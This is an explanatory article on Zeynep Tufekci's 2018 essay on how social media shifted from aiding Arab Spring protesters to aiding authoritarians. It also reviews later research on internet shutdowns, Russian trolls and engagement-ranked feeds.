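# Zeynep Tufekci's essay "How social media took us from Tahrir Square to Donald Trump"

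## What is the essay, and what had its author argued before?

*How social media took us from Tahrir Square to Donald Trump* is an essay by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci on the political effects of digital technology. The magazine MIT Technology Review published it on 14 August 2018. It has about 4,000 words in six numbered parts. It is about a reversal of opinion on platforms, which are services such as Facebook, YouTube and Twitter (now X) that carry what their users post and choose what each user sees. In 2011 many people praised the platforms for helping protesters bring down dictators, but by 2018 many blamed them for polarization, rising authoritarianism and foreign meddling in elections.

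The essay opened an issue of MIT Technology Review on technology and politics that came out during the techlash, the turn of public, press and political opinion against large technology companies. Five years earlier the magazine had put the words "Big Data Will Save Politics" on its cover, with a photograph of the singer Bono. That issue went on sale in January 2013, two months after Barack Obama was re-elected US president. In its press release, the magazine advertised the journalist Sasha Issenberg's account of how Obama's campaign had used data to assemble a winning coalition voter by voter (MIT Technology Review, 2013). The press release also advertised an article by the political operative Joe Trippi, "How Technology Has Restored the Soul of Politics".

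Gideon Lichfield, the editor in 2018, began his letter to readers, *Why the pessimists are winning, for now* (2018), by quoting the old cover. He now thought technology was about as likely to wreck politics as to rescue it. He wrote that the enthusiasts had either failed to imagine that opponents of democracy would use the same tools or assumed that truth would win anyway. He also cautioned, drawing on Tufekci's essay, that blaming technology alone for democracy's troubles would repeat the old mistake in reverse.

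Tufekci worked as a programmer in Turkey early in her career, according to the University of North Carolina's School of Information and Library Science. She was an associate professor at the school when the essay appeared. She is now a professor of sociology and public affairs at Princeton University and an opinion columnist for The New York Times.

### The Arab Spring and the problem of going first

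The Arab Spring was a wave of uprisings against authoritarian governments in the Middle East and North Africa. It began in Tunisia in December 2010, after a young street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire. Within a month the Tunisian president, Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali, had fled. Egyptians began their own protests on 25 January 2011, gathering mainly in Tahrir Square in central Cairo. Hosni Mubarak resigned on 11 February after thirty years in power. A council of generals replaced him, followed by an elected civilian government, which the army overthrew in 2013.

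Tufekci traveled in the region in 2011 and wrote about the uprisings that August in *New Media and the People-Powered Uprisings*, for MIT Technology Review. She found the revolts less puzzling than the decades of quiet before them. She argued that a small group can rule millions of people who dislike it by creating a collective action problem, in which people can get what they want only if many of them act together, but each has strong reasons not to act. The threat of torture and long prison terms deters people from being among the first to protest. Censorship keeps a protest in one area from spreading to the next, so the police can deal with each in turn, which Tufekci called "whack-a-protest". Governments need to keep protests separate because even a cruel state has limited resources and cannot arrest hundreds of thousands of people at once.

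Silence helps prevent protest by creating what social psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, the belief that one is alone in a view that many others hold but do not voice. Suppose 70 of a factory's 100 workers want the president gone. Each of the 70 would march if she expected at least 30 others to join her, since the police can jail a handful of people more easily than a crowd. But political talk is dangerous, so each has spoken frankly with only four friends. She counts four allies, mistakes the silence of the other 95 for loyalty, and stays home. The other 69 do the same, so nobody marches.

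Now suppose that 40 of the 70 "like" a dissident Facebook page, which is risky, but less so than marching. Any worker who looks at the page can count at least 39 other opponents, more than she needs. Her opinion of the president hasn't changed, but she can see that the others can make the same count, which gives her a reason to expect them in the street.

Thresholds also differ from person to person. Suppose ten of the workers would march whoever else came, twenty would join once they saw ten, and forty would join once they saw thirty. The first ten would then bring out the other sixty, through the kind of chain Tufekci called a cascade. The point of whack-a-protest is to prevent a cascade by having the police arrest the first ten before anyone sees them.

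Tufekci compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory, but the comparison is inexact. In the usual version, each prisoner does better by confessing whatever the other does, so learning the other's intentions should not change the choice. The workers in the example want to march if enough others will. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which information about other people can decide the outcome. This model supports her argument better than the prisoner's dilemma does.

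Facebook suited the purpose for several reasons. Arab users tended to have large networks of relatives, colleagues and acquaintances, and Facebook made it hard to divide them into separate audiences, so a political post reached all of them. Ben Ali had blocked the other video-sharing sites. In 2008, when the government isolated and crushed strikes in the mining region of Gafsa, Tunisia had only 28,000 Facebook users. It had more than a million when Bouazizi died. Tufekci also credited the broadcaster Al Jazeera and camera phones, and she described social media as a tool of the protesters' movement that could not topple a ruler by itself. She was still hopeful, writing that the region's rulers seemed to have found no effective answer to politics on social networks.

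In late February 2011, soon after Mubarak's fall, Tufekci and Christopher Wilson also surveyed more than a thousand people who had taken part in the Tahrir Square demonstrations. They published the results in *Social Media and the Decision to Participate in Political Protest* (2012). After controlling for other factors, they found that respondents who used social media had much higher odds of having attended on the first day, when nobody could know how many others would come. Half of the respondents had made and shared pictures or video of the demonstrations, mainly through Facebook. Because every respondent had protested, the survey can be used to compare early arrivals with later ones, but not protesters with people who stayed at home.

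In *Social media in the 2011 Egyptian uprising*, Brym, Godbout and colleagues (2014) used a Gallup poll of a representative sample of Egyptians to compare people who had demonstrated with people who wanted Mubarak gone but had not demonstrated. The demonstrators were more likely to have received news of the protests by text message and to trust new media, but no more likely to have used Facebook or Twitter for such news. Grievances, ties to organizations and freedom from family and other constraints distinguished the two groups better than media use did. Only about 4.5 percent of Egyptians had a Facebook account in January 2011.

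In *Launching Revolution*, Clarke and Kocak (2020) make a narrower claim that fits both sets of results. They argue that Facebook and Twitter helped produce the large protest on the first day, 25 January, and that this protest signaled to hesitant sympathizers that a revolution might be coming. The protesters whom the platforms helped bring out that day correspond to the first ten people in the factory example.

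### The quarrel over Obama's data

At a 2012 conference, Tufekci showed a video still of a young woman bleeding to death on a sidewalk during Iran's 2009 protests. She used it to argue that governments and news organizations were losing their power as gatekeepers, her word for those who decide which information reaches the public. Twitter retweeted the talk in a call for job applicants.

In November 2012, shortly after Obama's re-election, Tufekci challenged the optimists in a New York Times op-ed, "Beware the Smart Campaign." It was about microtargeting, which uses personal data to send different messages to small groups or individuals. Obama's campaign manager, Jim Messina, was proud of a "persuasion score" that his analysts had developed, but Tufekci doubted that such methods were good for democracy in the long run. In *My NYT Op-Ed*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology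 Policy, she asked what campaigns knew about voters, how they used it, and what rights voters had over records that might cover their browsing, shopping and social media. She later said that she had understated her fears and asked only for the kind of transparency and accountability that already applied to political advertising on television and radio.

The warning grew out of the same idea as her hopes for Tahrir. A dissident's Facebook post was powerful because everyone could see it at once, which gave people the shared knowledge that made protest possible in Cairo. A microtargeted message goes to one person, who cannot tell what her neighbors have received, so political argument loses that shared knowledge. Rivals and journalists also have trouble answering claims they never see.

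Ethan Roeder, who had run the data department of both Obama campaigns, published "I Am Not Big Brother" in the same newspaper a few weeks later. Tufekci recalled in the MIT Technology Review essay that he had dismissed worries like hers as "malarkey". *Obama Data Guru*, in Mother Jones, quoted the word in context. Roeder had applied it to a caricature of his job in which staff spy through parking-garage cameras and search the garbage for pages of diaries.

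Roeder's serious argument was that campaigns know no more about a person's online behavior than any retailer or news outlet. In his account of the method, quoted in Election Academy's *Roeder on Big Data* (2012), people give some data explicitly, in e-mails and comments, and some implicitly, through the buttons they click. A campaign can send a targeted e-mail, which may look like sorcery, simply because it remembers who the recipient is and what she likes. Statistical models then let it estimate how each person will behave, whereas older campaigns assumed that whole blocs would behave alike. Roeder thought this showed voters more respect. In a passage reproduced in Benton's *I Am Not Big Brother*, he was glad to see campaigns drop pollsters' labels such as "NASCAR dads" and treat each voter as a separate person.

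Mother Jones granted that the campaign had not searched confidential records, but disputed the comparison with a news outlet or a blogger. The campaign also held detailed donor histories and party files with notes on people's volunteering and the issues they cared about. Campaigns also bought consumer databases in bulk.

Roeder and Tufekci took opposite sides again at a conference in the spring of 2013. Sifry, who was in the audience, recalled in *Power Needs to Be Restored to Internet Users* (2018) that Roeder was blunter in person. Roeder told the room that politicians exist to manipulate people, so a finer form of manipulation was nothing new. "Campaigns do not care about privacy," Roeder said. "All campaigns care about is winning." But in a 2012 national survey from a team led by the communication scholar Joseph Turow, nearly nine in ten Americans said they did not want political ads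 tailored to their interests.

In a comment under Tufekci's post, Benjamin Mako Hill questioned how well the targeting worked. He found negative ads and photo opportunities no less troubling, and was not sure that the new methods were much more effective. Pacific Standard gathered evidence that supports him in *Obama's Not-So-Big Data*. Party registration and past turnout predicted whether and how people would vote far better than consumer data did. When the Obama campaign tested fundraising e-mails on different kinds of supporters, the same message usually did best with all of them. In experiments by the political scientists Eitan Hersh and Brian Schaffner, voters generally did not prefer a candidate who promised to fight for their group, and people outside the group sometimes liked the candidate less for it.

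In one trial from 2012, however, Obama's staff and volunteers made about 300,000 phone calls to a random sample of voters, and the people they reached became about four points more likely to support him. The analysts used the results to build a model that scored voters on how open they were to persuasion, the kind of scoring that had alarmed Tufekci. On the whole, the evidence from that year still supports Roeder's view of what microtargeting had achieved by then. Tufekci's complaint that it happened out of sight does not depend on the size of the effect, though a small effect makes it less urgent.

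Tufekci repeated the warning in a scholarly article, *Engineering the public* (2014), in the journal First Monday. She described a politics of computation built on large stores of personal data, targeting of individuals, opaque models, behavioral science and constant live experiments. She also described the rise of new power brokers who own the data or the social media sites. The op-ed had dealt with what campaigns did, but in the article she treated the companies as part of the problem too, and they are central to the 2018 essay. Her book on protest movements, *Twitter and Tear Gas*, appeared in 2017, between the article and the essay.

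### The argument of 2018 in outline

The essay combines Tufekci's work on protest with her work on data. Tufekci argues that the powerful learn to use the tools that first threaten them, and that the platforms have made this easy. In her account, attention is the scarce resource of the digital age. Platforms earn their money by holding attention and selling it to advertisers, so they try to raise engagement, measured in clicks, replies, shares and viewing time. When that business is combined with constant connection and people's loyalty to their own group, falsehood spreads easily, and even true information can leave people confused and unable to act. She also insists that technology was only the trigger, and that distrust, weak institutions and economic grievance were already present as underlying causes.

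The six parts run as follows.

1. In "The euphoria of discovery" Tufekci recalls the hopes of 2011 and the first signs that Egypt's generals were learning from the protesters.
2. "The audacity of hope" covers the praise for Obama's use of data and the hostile reception of her op-ed.
3. "The illusion of immunity" is about US security agencies, which left software flaws open in the belief that nobody else could exploit them.
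4. In "The power of the platforms" she describes how Facebook, Google and Twitter grew with almost no regulation, and how Donald Trump's campaign and Russian operatives used them.
5. "The lessons of the era" contains her explanation proper: the decline of old gatekeepers such as the press, the incentives of the algorithms that replaced them, the collapse of local newspapers, the tribal way in which people meet opposing views online, and the failure of American digital security in 2016.
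6. "The way forward" calls for tougher antitrust policy and an end to mass data collection in its present form, but leaves the larger task to the repair of political and economic institutions.

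## How did governments learn to use the tools of protest?

Tufekci wrote in her MIT Technology Review essay that "power always learns, and powerful tools always fall into its hands." Her main example is Egypt, where Hosni Mubarak's government cut off internet and mobile phone service across the country early on 28 January 2011, after three days of protest. Tufekci considered this a blunder. Less information came out of Tahrir Square, but foreign interest in Egypt jumped. Friends of the protesters flew in with satellite phones, so news organizations could still get the extra interviews and pictures they now wanted. In her view, Mubarak tried to control information, which the world already had too much of, when he needed to control people's limited attention.

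The generals who replaced Mubarak used social media more effectively than he had. They opened a Facebook page and published their communiqués only there, so anyone who wanted to read them had to use the same platform as the protesters. Government supporters also became active on social media. A few years later, an activist told Tufekci that dissidents had had more influence when they had Twitter to themselves. By then they were quarreling with one another while government supporters attacked them as traitors or foreigners. Tufekci thought this "patriotic" trolling was probably more common than attacks organized by governments, and a bigger threat to dissidents.

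These examples are stronger evidence that the generals learned to use the tools of protest than that doing so kept them in power. The army used troops to take over in July 2013, and the next month security forces killed at least 800 people while clearing a protest camp in Cairo's Rabaa al-Adawiya Square. Online harassment may have weakened the opposition before then, but the essay doesn't show by how much.

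### Did Mubarak's blackout backfire?

The political scientist Hassanpour (2017), in *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest*, compared the first day of protest, 25 January, with the first day of the blackout, 28 January. The Cairo protests had stayed in and around Tahrir Square until 28 January, when they spread across the city. By six that evening they had overwhelmed the police, so the government called in the army. In a 2011 conference version of the study, which Slee (2011) reviewed on his blog, Hassanpour counted eight separate protests in different parts of Cairo where there had been one.

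He gave three reasons, which Poynter (2011) quoted. The blackout drew in citizens who had been unaware of or uninterested in the unrest. It forced people to communicate face to face, which put more of them on the streets. It also decentralized the rebellion.

This argument relies on a model in which each person joins a protest once enough of her contacts have. Suppose a woman will go out when a third of the people she is in touch with are protesting. Online she follows thirty people, five of whom are protesting, so she stays home. When the network goes down, she is in touch only with nine neighbors. Three of them, a third, are protesting, so she joins them. This happens only because her threshold is a share of her contacts. If she needed a fixed number of companions, as the workers in the factory example did, losing contacts could keep her at home but never bring her out. If none of her neighbors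 were protesting, she would stay home during the blackout under either rule. Slee therefore read the study as a claim that communication networks change the shape of a protest, whatever their effect on its size.

Hassanpour's explanation also differs from Tufekci's, in that she stressed the attention of foreigners and he stressed what Egyptians did during the blackout. Both could be right, but the timing makes either hard to prove. 28 January was a Friday, and activists had already called a "Friday of Anger" for that day, when crowds would be leaving mosques all over Cairo. The protests would probably have been larger and more scattered than before even with working phones. No comparable Egyptian city kept its connections, so nobody can separate the effect of the blackout from the effect of the day. Slee found the argument possible but unconvincing. There is good evidence that the blackout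 failed to stop the protests, but much weaker evidence that it enlarged them.

### How flooding silences people

A user who finds a page blocked knows that somebody wanted to hide it and may go looking for a copy. Flooding leaves the page up but surrounds it with so much other material that few people see it.

Suppose 1,000 posts circulate in a town one evening, 100 of them about a riot, and a resident reads 50 at random. She will see about five posts on the riot. If officials add 9,000 posts about holidays and war heroes, she can expect to see one riot post every two evenings. She then has less reason to think her neighbors know about the riot, so pluralistic ignorance can return even though nobody has deleted any posts.

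False and contradictory posts take time to check, and a reader who cannot tell which reports are true may stop believing any of them. Tufekci argued that this gives authoritarians an advantage. Reformers must convince people that something is wrong and that there is a reasonable way to fix it, while authoritarians and extremists often need only spread enough distrust to keep people from acting together.

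The advantage is smaller when protesters want only to remove somebody. People who disagreed about nearly everything else could march for "Mubarak must go" without agreeing on what should follow. The asymmetry explains the years after 2011 more convincingly, when Egyptians had to agree on a new government. Rulers also have to persuade people of some things, for instance to keep soldiers obeying orders.

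The best-documented case of flooding comes from China. Journalists, scholars and Chinese internet users had long believed that the government hired people to argue with its critics online, for a rumored half a yuan per post. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) tested this belief using e-mails leaked by an anonymous blogger from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people. Local officials had sent the office copies of their posts to claim credit for them, and the researchers extracted 43,757 of these posts. Government agencies had produced more than 99 percent of them, and the researchers found no sign that anyone was paid per post.

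The researchers sorted a random sample of 200 posts by hand and found none that argued with critics or taunted foreign countries. If 5 percent of all the posts had done so, the sample would have missed them all only about once in 28,000 tries. They estimated that about 80 percent of the full set was cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to martyrs. Officials might have reported only their most cheerful work, so the researchers also collected 167,977 posts from 498 accounts named in the e-mails. Among these, cheerleading made up 51 percent and argument still only 6 percent. After extending the analysis to other counties, they estimated that the government fabricated about 448 million posts a year.

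The posts came in bursts. After riots in Shanshan, in Xinjiang, the Zhanggong office reported within hours that it had produced hundreds of posts on topics such as local economic development and President Xi Jinping's "China Dream". King and colleagues inferred that the posts were meant to distract people from events that might bring crowds together.

This strongly supports Tufekci's claim that governments compete for attention. It fits her account of harassment less well, since these officials avoided quarrels. The e-mails record only what officials posted, and nobody knows how many readers lost interest in the riots as a result. Flooding also did not replace blocking. Chinese censors allow much criticism but remove discussion that could lead to collective action, so the two methods work together.

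### Movements that form too quickly

In *Twitter and Tear Gas*, Tufekci traced part of the problem to the movements themselves. The organizers of the 1963 March on Washington spent months arranging transport, food, sound equipment and speakers for about a quarter of a million people. Doing this tedious work together taught them to settle disputes and make decisions, skills they needed again when they turned to Congress. A movement that fills a square in a few days through Facebook can be just as large without doing any of this work. It may have no agreed way to choose representatives, change tactics or decide which concessions to accept.

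Tufekci called the result a tactical freeze. She had seen one in Istanbul in 2013, when the government offered talks and the people occupying Gezi Park to save it from development struggled over who could speak for them. She also argued that a government can learn less from the size of a crowd than it used to. Unlike a march that took a year to organize, one that took a week may not be evidence of an organization that can do other things, such as win elections.

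Egypt doesn't fit this argument well. The Muslim Brotherhood had been organizing there since 1928 and won the presidential election of 2012, yet the army crushed it a year later. Slow organizing helps a movement negotiate and compete for votes, but it may offer little protection against soldiers willing to shoot.

### Shutdowns since 2011

After Mubarak's fall, many observers expected blackouts to fail. *Unplugging a Nation*, an article in the Fletcher Forum, concluded that the Egyptian shutdown was ultimately ineffective and disproportionately harmed apolitical people. It predicted that activists' technical skill would outpace the government's. Tufekci's contrast between Mubarak and the generals also suggests that a government that has learned from Egypt's shutdown will stop cutting connections.

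Governments have cut or blocked internet services more often in recent years. In *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, a report for the digital rights group Access Now, Rosson and Anthonio (2026) counted at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Armed conflict accounted for 125 of the 2025 shutdowns, and protests and political instability for 64. The totals are a rough guide to severity, because a block on one messaging app and a national blackout both count as shutdowns. Methods have also become more varied. In 2025, the authorities in Togo responded to protests by blocking several platforms and slowing the internet from nine in the morning until midnight, every day for more than two months. Governments cut satellite internet services 14 times in 2025, up from four in 2024.

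The advocacy organization Freedom House scores countries on censorship, surveillance and other limits on internet use. Its latest review, *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), reported a sixteenth consecutive year of global decline in internet freedom. Between June 2025 and May 2026, conditions worsened in 16 of the 38 countries assessed and improved in eight. Freedom House had paused its coverage of 34 other countries, so the latest figures cover fewer countries than earlier ones.

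Nepal is the clearest recent case of a ban that backfired. UN News (2026) reported that the government suspended 26 social media and messaging platforms in September 2025. The government said the companies had not registered under new rules. Young Nepalis were already angry about corruption and had been using TikTok, which had registered and stayed open, to share posts about the luxuries of politicians' children. On 8 September they marched in Kathmandu, and police killed 19 people. The government lifted the ban that night. Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned the next day as crowds burned government buildings, and a former chief justice, Sushila Karki, soon became interim prime minister.

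The ban gave millions of people a personal grievance at once, much as Hassanpour supposed the Egyptian blackout had done, and it left them enough of the internet to organize. But the uprising grew after the platforms came back, when people were protesting about the killings as well as corruption. The ban therefore seems to have started the crisis but not to have been enough to bring down the government.

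In Iran the authorities went much further and kept power. Protests over economic hardship and the collapse of the currency began in Tehran on 28 December 2025 and spread to other cities. For the first week the government disrupted connections near the protests but left the national network running, according to Filterwatch (2026), which monitors the Iranian internet. A near-total blackout began on 8 January and lasted about 20 days. According to Vesteinsson, the authorities killed thousands of people and imprisoned about 50,000 during the crackdown. Rosson and Anthonio reported 7,002 confirmed killings by 12 February, with more than 11,730 cases still under investigation. Some estimates reach 30,000. The figures differ partly because the blackout made deaths harder to document.

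The January protests did not bring down the government. No one can know what might have happened next, because the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February and airstrikes killed the Supreme Leader. The authorities then imposed a second national shutdown, which lasted about 88 days. They jammed the satellite service Starlink and let telecommunications companies sell access to the global internet, at five times the usual price, to customers who accepted surveillance. Unlike Mubarak's shutdown, which cut off supporters and opponents alike, the Iranian system spares people the government wants to keep content, which removes one reason a blackout might backfire.

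A government can survive an internet shutdown it orders, as Iran's did. But the shutdown may not have ended the protests there, since mass killing could have ended them even with the internet on. The conduct of the security forces probably matters more than the blackout. In Egypt the army stayed practically neutral after 28 January, whereas Iranian forces fired on crowds. Tufekci thought Mubarak had been foolish to attract foreign attention, but such attention did not stop the Iranian forces.

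Sheikh Hasina's government in Bangladesh also cut internet connections during an uprising in 2024, and fell that August. The country has since recorded the largest improvement in Freedom House's review two years running, so government control does not always grow. Students had led the revolt, but the long-established Bangladesh Nationalist Party won the February 2026 election, which also fits the argument of *Twitter and Tear Gas*.

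Statistical studies have not settled what effect internet shutdowns have, either. *Disconnecting Dissent*, a paper on shutdowns and unrest, cites earlier work that linked shutdowns to more deaths and repression in Syria and to more protests and riots in India. Governments tend to cut connections when they expect trouble or plan violence, so these links could appear even if the shutdowns had no effect.

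### Russia and the US election of 2016

Tufekci's last example is a government that used these methods abroad, and she blamed part of its success on American overconfidence. The US National Security Agency collected software flaws it could use for spying. Its doctrine of "nobody but us" (NOBUS) held that some flaws could safely be left unrepaired because no other country had the skill or computing power to exploit them. Tufekci argued that this made everyone less secure, including Americans, and that US institutions were thinking about supercomputers when they should also have been thinking about attention.

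The doctrine did prove dangerous. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published stolen NSA tools, so criminals and governments no longer needed to match the agency's skill to use them. Within weeks the WannaCry attack used one of the tools to lock computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. But NOBUS explains little about 2016. As Tufekci herself noted, John Podesta of Hillary Clinton's campaign lost his e-mails to phishing, a fake message that tricks someone into giving up a password. Repairing every flaw the NSA knew of would not have prevented that.

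The essay also treats two Russian operations as one. It describes operatives who bought tools with Bitcoin to hack Democratic officials and "then used these tools" to set up fake local news outlets and pose as American activists. US prosecutors had already charged two separate groups. On 16 February 2018, they accused 13 Russians and three companies, including the Internet Research Agency in St. Petersburg, of running fake American accounts. On 13 July, they accused 12 officers of Russian military intelligence of stealing and releasing the e-mails. The second indictment is the one that described hackers paying for servers with Bitcoin. The two groups' methods overlapped, because the officers also allegedly invented some American Facebook users to publicize the stolen material. The essay also calls Podesta the manager of Clinton's campaign, but he was its chairman, and Robby Mook was its manager.

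The error in the title is minor, but merging the operations matters more because researchers have been able to test the effect of the trolls much better than that of the leaks. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied 1,496 Americans who answered surveys in April and October 2016 and shared their Twitter account names. They collected posts from the accounts these people followed and looked for messages from the Russian trolls.

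One percent of the respondents, or about 15 people, accounted for 70 percent of the exposures. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many exposures as Democrats or independents, so the posts mostly reached people who already favored Trump. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organizations and 35 from politicians.

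Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes between surveys in respondents' views on eight issues, how far apart they thought the candidates stood, or their votes. The estimated effect on the vote was 0.18 percentage points against Trump, with an uncertainty range from 1.15 points against him to 0.78 in his favor. These results make a large direct effect on Twitter users unlikely. They are weaker evidence about Tufekci's claim that the trolls wanted to divide people more than to persuade them, because the surveys did not measure how much respondents disliked or distrusted the other side. The researchers could also see only which posts entered a feed, not which ones people read. They suggested that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked.

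WikiLeaks published more than 19,000 e-mails from the Democratic National Committee in July 2016 and released Podesta's in installments during the last month of the campaign. Tufekci called the releases a form of censorship, because journalists spent their limited time on mostly irrelevant messages and gave both candidates less scrutiny than they deserved. The leaks could therefore affect voters who watched the evening news but never saw a troll's post. In the Twitter study, an article about Podesta's e-mails would count among the 106 daily posts from news organizations, which made the Russian effort look small by comparison.

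Measuring the effect of the leaks would require knowing what journalists would have covered without them. It would also require separating the stolen e-mails from the older scandal over Clinton's private e-mail server, which Tufekci blurs with the leaks. The server story began in 2015, and the FBI director revived it eleven days before the election for reasons unrelated to the Russian theft. Some of the stolen messages were legitimate news, since they showed Democratic officials favoring Clinton over Bernie Sanders, and the party's chairwoman resigned over them. Tufekci's account of censorship by distraction is plausible for the rest, but the troll study neither confirms nor refutes it.

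## Do platforms that sell attention spread outrage and falsehood?

The Russian trolls reached Americans through platforms whose business is selling advertising, and Tufekci's MIT Technology Review essay centers its explanation on that business. Because the platforms' income depends on engagement, their algorithms favor shocking and infuriating material, which holds people's attention whether or not it is true. This aligns each company's financial interest with that of anyone who supplies such material, even if nobody at the company likes it. Tufekci grants that the old gatekeepers failed in many ways, but writes that the new ones "succeed by fueling mistrust and doubt, as long as the clicks keep coming."

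The essay moves quickly from what an algorithm shows people to what they think, feel or do after seeing it. Researchers who have measured both have found that algorithms affect what people see much more than how they respond.

### One post in a ranked feed

Suppose a feed scores each post by the chance that a user will like it, reply to it or share it, counting a like as 1 point, a reply as 10 and a share as 20. (All numbers here are invented.) One resident of a town posts that the council has delayed the opening of a library. The feed's model predicts that 8 percent of users will like the post, 1 percent will reply and 1 percent will share it, so it scores 0.08 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.38. Another resident falsely claims that councillors stole the library's money. The model predicts 5 percent likes, 6 percent replies and 4 percent shares, for a score of 0.05 + 0.60 + 0.80 = 1.45. The feed ranks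 the accusation above the news of the delay, although the model predicts fewer likes for it. The formula doesn't measure truth, and an expected reply that calls the accusation a lie raises the score as much as one that agrees.

Ranking also affects virality, the rapid spread of a message from user to user. If 1,000 people see the accusation, 40 share it. Suppose each share reaches 30 more people. The accusation then gets 1,200 new viewers, whose shares bring in another 1,440, and the audience keeps growing. The report of the delay gets only ten shares from its first 1,000 viewers, so it reaches 300 more people, then 90, and soon stops spreading. But if the feed placed the accusation lower, so that only 15 people per share scrolled far enough to see it, its audience would also shrink, from 1,000 to 600 to 360.

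### What algorithms put on the screen

Twitter's real system resembled this one. In April 2023 it predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). That February, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated the tweets with the two sets mixed together.

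The algorithm's tweets expressed more hostility toward the user's political opponents than the newest tweets did, by 0.24 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a tweet from the average). Its political tweets were also angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Users said they wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the newest ones, although Twitter's own tests had shown that the algorithm kept people on the site longer. This strongly supports Tufekci's view that a company can profit from political material its users would rather not see.

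Entertainment holds people's attention as well as outrage does. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the algorithmic and chronological feeds on X, formerly Twitter, in 2023. The algorithm showed posts from political activists 27 percent more often than the chronological feed did and posts from news organizations 58 percent less often, which fits the essay's account of old gatekeepers losing ground. But entertainment gained nine percentage points, compared with six for activists. Advertisers can also discourage platforms from carrying extreme material. In 2017 several large companies stopped advertising on YouTube after finding their ads beside extremist videos, so more viewing time does not always mean more income.

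Facebook fits the essay's argument less well, because its algorithm seems to have increased incivility while reducing falsehood. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment run with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election. The researchers recruited more than 20,000 consenting users on each platform and gave some of them a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language but more content from untrustworthy sources. The share of content from such sources was 40.9 percent lower in Facebook's ranked feed than in the chronological one.

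Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that the algorithm Guess and colleagues studied was not Facebook's usual one. Meta had made 63 emergency changes around the November election, some meant to suppress false claims of voter fraud, and Guess and colleagues had not reported them. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 percent in that period.

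Undoing a 24 percent drop would still leave the ranked feed about 22 percent below the chronological one. This is a rough check, since the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, but it suggests that the emergency changes explain only part of the result. The episode also supports Tufekci because it shows that Meta could reduce falsehood when it chose to. Bagchi and colleagues cited Facebook employees who said the company later dropped the safeguards for the sake of growth.

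Most Facebook users saw little from sources known to spread falsehoods. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, examined the feeds of all active American adults on the two platforms. Such sources supplied 1.1 percent of what the median Facebook user saw, but 23 percent of users received nearly 80 percent of all content from them. These sources supplied about 60 percent of the political and social content from pages and groups seen by the most exposed 2.5 percent of users.

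In the University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu pointed out a large gap in these figures. A source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checkers had caught it twice. COVID-19 vaccines are the only subject on which researchers have estimated what the checkers missed. On that subject, unflagged misleading posts had about 46 times the total impact of flagged ones.

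### What changes in people

For three months, Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues also removed posts by repeat offenders from the feeds of half of their nearly 16,000 volunteers. Exposure fell by about 70 percent, but the volunteers' beliefs, trust in the media and attitudes toward the other party did not measurably change. The treatment removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. Guess and colleagues had changed the whole feed and also found no detectable effect on political attitudes.

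Gauthier and colleagues found a possible reason for such null results. They paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who switched the algorithmic feed off did not change their views, as on Facebook. But users who switched it on became more conservative on several current issues. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favorably. They also began following conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if they returned to the chronological feed. Experiments that turn an algorithm off may therefore miss effects it has already had.

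The people who switched on the algorithmic feed had earlier chosen the chronological one, which only 24 percent of participants used, and they may differ from other users in ways the surveys missed. Switching moved their views toward one party's positions but had no effect on affective polarization, which is dislike and distrust of the other political side, as distinct from disagreement over policy.

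Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, found that reordering people's feeds did change their feelings toward the other party. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that used a language model to identify posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. For ten days, the extension moved these posts down for some users and up for others. On a 100-point scale, people who saw fewer of the posts felt about two points warmer toward the other party, and people who saw more felt about two points colder.

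The researchers compared this with about three years of ordinary change in the United States, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. Users with less hostile feeds also spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes, so a company that reduced hostility might lose a little engagement. The experiment isolated hostile posts, whereas X's algorithm mixes them with entertainment and much else. That may be why Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm as a whole had no effect on affective polarization.

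All these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people while politicians, newspapers and activists kept writing for the usual algorithm. If the hope of going viral has made public argument angrier, a chronological feed will be angrier too, and comparing it with the algorithmic feed will miss that effect.

### YouTube's recommendations

The essay cites a Wall Street Journal investigation from early 2018 that found YouTube tended to suggest edgier versions of whatever people were watching. It also repeats a joke about "three degrees of Alex Jones", meaning that no video was more than three recommendations from one by the conspiracy theorist who called the Sandy Hook school shooting a hoax. In a New York Times column that March, Tufekci had written that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century."

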